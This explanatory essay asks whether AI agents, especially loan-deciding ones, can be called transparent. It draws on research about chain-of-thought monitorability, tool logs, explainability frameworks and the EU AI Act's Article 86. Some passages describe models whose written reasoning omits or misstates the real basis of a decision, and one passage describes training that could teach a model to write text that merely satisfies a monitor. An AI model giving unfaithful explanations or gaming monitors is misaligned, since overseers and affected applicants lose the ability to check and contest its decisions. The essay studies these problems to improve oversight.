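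OpenAI forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though its researchers acknowledge that the forecast rests on imperfect measures. A model that could solve a problem without writing may still use what it writes, just as a person who can add two prices in her head may rely on the sum she has put on paper. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports this forecast. It reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the systems the institute had tested before their release.

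In the loan agent, an older model might have had to write down that 12,000 is a third of 36,000 before it could use the result. If a newer model can go straight from the application to a decision, the same sentence may have no effect on the outcome. The applicant would see no difference between the two texts, although only the first would contain a real step.

### Training that ties the text to the answer

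*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can make chains of thought easier to monitor, even when that isn't a goal of the training. Training on tasks of medium difficulty helped, but training on excessively hard tasks brought almost no benefit. In testing, the models' reasoning was also less monitorable on harder tasks, where people probably need explanations most.

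Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that pursues the goal directly. It rewards chains of thought for how much information they carry about the model's own output, measured as mutual information:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

*H*(*Y*) is a reader's uncertainty about the output *Y* before reading the chain of thought *C*, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty after reading it. If a loan agent approves half of all applications, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about a decision. If the chain of thought lets the reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the chain of thought carries 0.53 bits of information about the decision.

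The method doesn't need human-labelled examples. It also avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to write text that merely satisfies the monitor. Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues tested the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative for different reasons, and it improved monitoring in all three. In models without such problems, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

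These results suggest that the trend towards less informative text is partly a choice, because developers can train against it. But informative text doesn't always explain a decision. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that a chain of thought must carry some information about the output for monitoring to work, but that this isn't enough. A chain that said only "I will refuse" would fully reveal the loan decision without giving a reason. A false reason could also reveal the decision if it always accompanied refusals. To make the loan agent transparent, training would have to make its decision depend on the stated reasons, and researchers would have to check this by changing those reasons.

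### Logged actions as steps

A language-model agent may also act by calling other programs, known as tools, to search a database, run a calculation or send a message. The software around the model can log each call with its input and output, and this log doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, argue that explaining such an agent means explaining a series of events, while most existing methods explain one output at a time. They propose a standard record of each run, with a summary of the plan, the tools' inputs and outputs, and a way to check that nobody has altered the evidence.

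For a loan application, the log might contain four entries:

1. The agent opened the application and found an income of 36,000 and debt payments of 15,000.
2. It asked a credit agency about the applicant, and the agency reported two missed payments.
3. It used a calculator, which returned 15,000 / 36,000 = 42%.
4. It sent a refusal.

The applicant can understand the input and output of each entry. If she has missed only one payment, she can see that the agency's report is wrong. If the software records every call correctly, the log is also more trustworthy than a chain of thought, because the model doesn't write the log.

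But the log doesn't show how the agent reached its decision between the third and fourth entries. The agent may have refused her because of the missed payments, the 42%, or something in the application that doesn't appear in any tool call. The chain of thought may give a reason, but then the reader has to rely on the model's text again.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in a study of how people follow an agent's actions. Spreadsheets make a good test because an agent can change hundreds of cells at once, and the cells display the results of its formulas instead of the formulas themselves. The researchers first built a simple agent for Microsoft Excel that paused after each step, described in plain language what it had done and highlighted the cells it had changed. Eight people used it to work out what a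 food warehouse should reorder.

The participants liked having steps, which made the work easier to check, but one pointed out that the agent didn't explain why it had chosen one option over others. Three wanted to ask follow-up questions, and four said they could see the new values but not the calculations behind them. Five were reluctant to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later steps. So they knew what the agent had done, but they couldn't predict and intervene as people who really understood it should be able to.

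The size of the steps also mattered, because very small steps interrupted people's work and large ones were hard to check. The improved agent, PISTA, therefore pauses only when it changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula and the cells involved. Users can ask about the step or correct it, and the agent then redoes the steps that depend on it and keeps the old version for comparison.

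Sixteen people tried both PISTA and an ordinary agent of similar ability. With PISTA, they found mistakes they would have missed in the finished spreadsheet, and the results made more sense to them. The study was small, and because PISTA differed from the other agent in several ways at once, it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from seeing the steps and how much from being able to change them. The eight people in the first study were also far from typical bank customers. Six worked in computer science or electrical engineering, and all often used language models.

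Follow-up questions don't fully solve the problem, because when a user asks why PISTA chose a certain formula, the answer is more text from a language model and may be as incomplete as a chain of thought. The spreadsheet, by contrast, uses the formula itself to calculate the result.

A bank could investigate the gap in its log by rerunning the agent with one entry changed. It would need many runs of each version because language models don't always give the same answer twice. If the agent refused the applicant in 95 of 100 runs when the credit agency reported two missed payments, and in 20 of 100 when it reported one, the report clearly made a difference. The applicant would then know what to dispute, although neither she nor the bank would know how the model had weighed the report against her debts.

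The bank could also have the loan agent use its language model only to extract the applicant's income, debts and payment history from her documents, and then apply the bank's written rules to these facts. Young describes similar earlier work by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a small program, and running the program produces the answer. The rules would actually determine the loan decision, and a lay person could follow their steps. How the model read the documents would remain opaque, but the applicant could compare the extracted facts with her own papers.

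## Whether two classes are enough

A loan agent that reads documents with a language model and then applies written rules is opaque in one part and easy to follow in the other, but the two-class test puts the whole agent in one class. The test also puts a program with four thousand readable rules in the same class as a large neural network. Several groups of researchers have proposed finer distinctions.

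### Three classes, or four

Doran and colleagues use three classes and suggest a fourth:

- In an opaque system, users can't see how inputs lead to outputs, either because the owner keeps this secret or because looking inside gives no insight into the reasoning.
- In an interpretable system, users can study and understand the mathematics that connects inputs to outputs, for example by comparing the weights in a regression model.
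- A comprehensible system outputs symbols with its decision, usually words or pictures, which users can relate to the input.
- A truly explainable system would also do the reasoning that connects those symbols to the decision, so that users didn't have to.

A system can be interpretable without being comprehensible, and its inner workings can be opaque even when it is comprehensible. Doran and colleagues compare this to a doctor who tells a patient the main findings behind a diagnosis but can explain the technical argument to a colleague.

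They propose the fourth class because two users can construct different explanations from the same symbols. If a system labels a photograph "factory" and lists the objects in it, users have to supply the knowledge that factories contain such objects. A reasoning program could take that knowledge from a database and deduce the label. The deduction would show that "factory" is a sensible label for these objects, but not that the image network produced it for that reason. So even a truly explainable system could fail the two-part test, because its explanation might not be faithful.

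*A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) arranges its three classes as stages. A system is incomprehensible if it does not disclose its goals and decisions, interpretable if it does, and understandable if it also clarifies how they are related. In the paper's example, a robot and a human teammate search a collapsed house. If the robot heads for the kitchen without saying anything, the teammate cannot tell why. If it announces that they should search the kitchen, she can guess that something there is urgent. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people, she knows why they should search there.

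Disclosing a decision without the reason for it can mislead teammates. A teammate who hears that a robot will save all children first might conclude that the area contains many children and few adults, when the real reason is a norm that children are the most vulnerable.

This scheme connects each class with what people can do. Verhagen and colleagues argue that a person can overrule a robot or direct its work with disclosure alone, but needs clarification to contest its reasoning or predict its decisions. They present this as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by pausing a simulated rescue at random moments and asking people which room the robot will search next. That would come close to testing the understanding condition. However, when they write about verifying an explanation, they mean only that users check whether it makes sense and sounds valid, so a plausible but false reason could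 pass.

### A scale that depends on the reader

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, replace classes with a continuous scale. They define explainability as a process that leads to understanding:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given". A person reasons about what she can see of a system, given what she already knows, so two people can understand the same system to different degrees.

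Anyone who can follow branches and knows what the features mean can reason about a drawing of a small decision tree. A drawing of a huge tree is just as transparent in this sense, but most readers can't reason about it. An algorithm can do part of the reasoning for them by finding a neighbouring branch that leads to the opposite decision. If a tree with four thousand rules refuses an applicant a loan, the algorithm might find that she would have got it with one fewer missed payment. Small trees can mislead people too. Sokol and Flach cite a study in which lay people wrongly took the feature at the top of a tree to be the most important.

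On such a scale, the two-part test places its only dividing line very near the bottom, because any improvement in understanding counts. An explanation that raised people's accuracy by 5 percentage points would get the same verdict as one that raised it by 40, as long as both results were statistically reliable.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) classifies explanations along three dimensions. Source is whether the explanation comes from the process that made the decision or from an outside reconstruction. Depth is whether it covers only how the model used the facts of a case or also how training produced the model. Scope is whether it justifies particular decisions or teaches people about the system more generally. The two-part test is strict about source, since it requires the agent's own steps, but it doesn't require any explanation of training.

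Sheh and Monteath also give an example to show that a model's form guarantees little about whether a person can understand it. Suppose a bank wants to approve anyone whose savings exceed their debts. The rule is simple, but a decision tree that compares one figure at a time with a fixed limit can't represent it exactly. If the tree divides both figures at every 1,000 up to 10,000, it creates a grid of 100 squares and has to treat everyone in a square alike. In the ten squares on the diagonal, savings and debts fall in the same band, so the tree can't tell which is larger. If applicants are spread evenly across the grid, it gets half of the people in those squares wrong, or 5% of all applicants. Finer divisions would reduce the errors but add comparisons. Each comparison is readable, but none of them compares savings with debts. Sheh and Monteath consider such a tree no more informative to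 a person than the weights of a neural network.

### Levels and scoresheets

Graded tools record what users can get from an agent. The IEEE P7001 standard has separate levels for five groups: end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise the levels for end users:

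| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | General information about how the system works |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about specific cases |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user |

These levels don't correspond to the two conditions. A bank could answer "what if?" questions about the network version of its loan agent without knowing of any steps inside.

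The scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues has many separate entries instead of one level. Assessors record how reliable a system's explanations are and why, whether and how well users can find out how the system works, and which kinds of question it can answer about particular decisions. The researchers filled in the sheet for six systems. They expected ChatGPT to explain its suggestions for activities in a city poorly, but it gave many kinds of explanation. However, they found no information about measures to make these explanations reflect its actual reasons, so they concluded that users couldn't rely on them. A coffee-serving robot had the opposite problem. Its planner kept a reliable log of what it did and why, but developers had to put the explanations together by hand.

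They also suggest catching unfaithful explanations by looking for two cases where the system behaves differently but its explanation mentions only what the cases have in common. If a loan agent approves one applicant and refuses another, and explains the refusal only by an income and debts that both share, it has left out whatever made the difference. The scoresheet needs more testing, because only its three authors had used it when they published it.

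*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework for language-model agents, ranks transparency in three tiers. At the first, an agent shows its code and its developers' instructions. At the second, it explains its reasons in words, and at the third, it shows how its internal parts produced the decision. The tiers get technically harder, but the highest may be the least useful to a lay person. An example of the third tier is a household robot that shows which neurons respond to an object's shape and colour. A true sentence about why it picked up the object would probably help its owner more.

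### Four agents compared

None of these researchers classified the four agents below, but their definitions suggest where each would go if the user were a lay person.

| Agent | Two-part test | Doran and colleagues | Verhagen and colleagues | Sokol and Flach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three loan rules, sent with each decision | Transparent | Interpretable and comprehensible | Understandable | Near the explainable end |
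| Four thousand rules, available as a printout | Opaque | Interpretable | Interpretable | Transparent, but hard to reason about |
| Neural policy that acts without comment | Opaque | Opaque | Incomprehensible | Near the opaque end |
| Language-model agent that gives written reasons | Opaque, unless tests confirm the reasons and show that they help | Comprehensible | Understandable | Depends on whether the reasons are true |

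The schemes give matching results for the loan rules only because the bank sends the rules out. If the bank kept them secret, Doran and colleagues would call the agent opaque and Verhagen and colleagues would call it incomprehensible, but it would still be transparent under the two-part test.

The disagreement about the four thousand rules is over who must be able to understand them. Under Doran and colleagues' definition, an interpretable system requires users with some technical knowledge, and the rules qualify because a programmer could study them one by one. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) make a similar distinction for linear models in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*. They call these models interpretable to a reasonably skilled user but not explainable by themselves, because the weights will likely mean nothing to a lay person. Verhagen and colleagues' definition also makes the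 system interpretable, but because the bank has disclosed the rules without clarifying them.

All four schemes put the silent neural policy at or near the bottom. But if a programmer made it announce each action with a message such as "I am going to the kitchen", Verhagen and colleagues would class it as interpretable. The announcements would help anyone in its way, but the network would choose its actions as before, so the two-part test would still class it as opaque.

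The schemes disagree most seriously about the language-model agent. It outputs words that a user can relate to the input, which makes it comprehensible, and it links its decision to reasons, which seems enough to make it understandable. But chains of thought often leave out something that changed the answer. A bank could therefore put this agent in the top class of one scheme based on text that doesn't explain why it refuses loans. This difference is the best reason to prefer the two-part test for loans.

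### Agents with one opaque part

Many robots combine a neural network that recognises objects with a planner that follows rules. Suppose such a robot breaks a vase by putting it in the dishwasher. The planner's log shows that the network labelled the vase "drinking glass", and that a rule sends used drinking glasses to the dishwasher. The owner now knows that the error was in the label rather than the rule, but nobody can tell her why the network mislabelled the vase.

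On a strict reading, the step condition makes the whole robot opaque, because the steps must run all the way from input to decision, and nobody can state the procedure that leads from the camera image to the label. On a looser reading, a bank could train a large network to label applicants "creditworthy" or "not creditworthy", add the rule "if creditworthy, approve", and call the result a rule-based agent.

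But the strict reading would leave few transparent agents outside office software. Its choice of where reasoning begins also seems arbitrary. The three loan rules use an income figure that may come from a clerk, a payroll program or a network that reads scanned payslips, and the rules work the same way in each case.

Whether a lay person can check the opaque part's output matters more. The robot's owner can see that the object is a vase, and an applicant can compare the income in her file with her payslip, without knowing how the network got its result. An applicant can't check "not creditworthy" this way, because that label is the judgement she wants to dispute. So a tester could reasonably treat a recognised object or an extracted income as an input, and apply the test to the reasoning that follows. The tester would have to say so, because the verdict would cover only part of the agent.

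Even when a person can check each label, having more labels makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. If the network labels each object correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all ten objects in a kitchen right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In about 40% of kitchens, the planner's explanations will accurately describe plans based on at least one false label.

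Classifying each part of an agent separately shows which questions about the agent have good answers. One system that Winikoff and colleagues assessed is a taxi agent with three levels. A learned policy chooses goals, a planner works out how to reach them, and another learned policy carries out the individual actions. The planner's records can reliably show why a plan suits its goal, but not why the agent chose that goal. Someone left waiting at the kerb would want to know why the agent chose to pick up a different passenger. The researchers prefer a single scoresheet with notes on which part each answer applies to, and suggest separate sheets if the notes become too cluttered.

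However, an applicant gets one decision, and explanations of the agent's other parts don't help her if the part that led to her refusal is left unexplained. The whole agent should probably count as opaque for a particular decision if an opaque part made the judgement in dispute.

### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The current wording is in *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider these harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation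 for "clear and meaningful explanations" of both the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Loan agents probably fall under this article. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, confirms in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

The article applies to individual decisions instead of sorting agents into classes, as the two-part test does. A bank owes the explanation whether its agent uses three rules or a billion weights. The explanation must include the main elements of the decision, which could be much less than a full set of steps. It must also describe the AI system's role in the procedure, which the test doesn't cover. An applicant should be able to learn, for instance, whether a loan officer considered her case or simply accepted the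 agent's score. But the article doesn't specify how a bank should identify the main elements of a large network's decision.

Gyevnar and colleagues, who wrote before the EU adopted the Act, argue that the law treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable, while AI researchers tend to treat it as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself. On the legal view, a bank should judge an explanation by what the applicant can do with it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, also says that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions.

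Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Data protection law covers decisions based solely on automated processing, as in the Court of Justice's ruling on CK's phone contract. The new right will therefore probably have limited practical impact, according to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. It may add most where a loan officer makes the final decision using an agent's output.

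The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, these rules, including the ones that determine which systems are high-risk, now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, so people probably can't make much use of it until the classification rules apply.

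If a system is already on the market by then, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use it only once its design changes significantly. A bank that kept using an unchanged loan agent might never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation, though it would still have duties under data protection law. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The amendment also sorts AI systems by technique, with codes for symbolic systems, machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies (including agentic AI). Authorities use the codes to record which kinds of system an inspection body is competent to assess. The nurse scheduler, which searches for a schedule with the lowest penalty, would get the same code as the three loan rules. Sharing a code makes sense for choosing an inspector, who needs to know the technique, but the code doesn't show whether a nurse or a loan applicant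 could follow either agent's reasoning.

### The case for a yes-or-no answer

The best argument for keeping two classes is that somebody eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a bank should let an agent refuse loans. If the bank used the P7001 levels, it would have to choose a minimum level, which would divide agents into two classes again. With a fixed test, developers at least know the threshold before they build the agent.

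A test with two required conditions also keeps strength in one area from making up for failure in another. Suppose a bank gave agents a point for each kind of question they could answer. A chatbot that answered "why?", "why not?" and "what if?" could outscore the coffee robot's planner, even though only the planner's explanations were reliable. Winikoff and colleagues avoid this problem by not adding up their scoresheet, but a hurried buyer could still count the ticks. Under the two-part test, an agent that gives unfaithful explanations fails no matter how many kinds of question it answers.

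This strictness is necessary only in some cases. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible explanation may be enough when a service robot surprises someone, as long as the explanation fits what the robot does. They think accident investigations and legal compliance require the true reason. An applicant with a right to contest a loan refusal surely needs the true reason too.

Two classes are probably enough for deciding whether to allow an agent, but the word "opaque" doesn't tell a developer what to fix. The four thousand rules may only need pruning, or a tool that picks out the relevant ones. The neural policy may need replacing, and the language-model agent needs experiments to find out whether its stated reasons affect its decisions. The test already provides most of this information, because an agent can meet both conditions, only the step condition, or neither. Reporting which condition failed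 would in effect create three classes without new definitions.

Any test with a cutoff has trouble classifying agents near the line. In the bank's experiment with 200 people, the explanatory effect had a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If an explanation improved accuracy by 2 points, only about one experiment in six would show a statistically significant benefit, so the same agent could easily pass one test and fail the next. The bank could decide in advance how large an improvement it considers worthwhile, say 10 points, and publish the measured effect along with the verdict.
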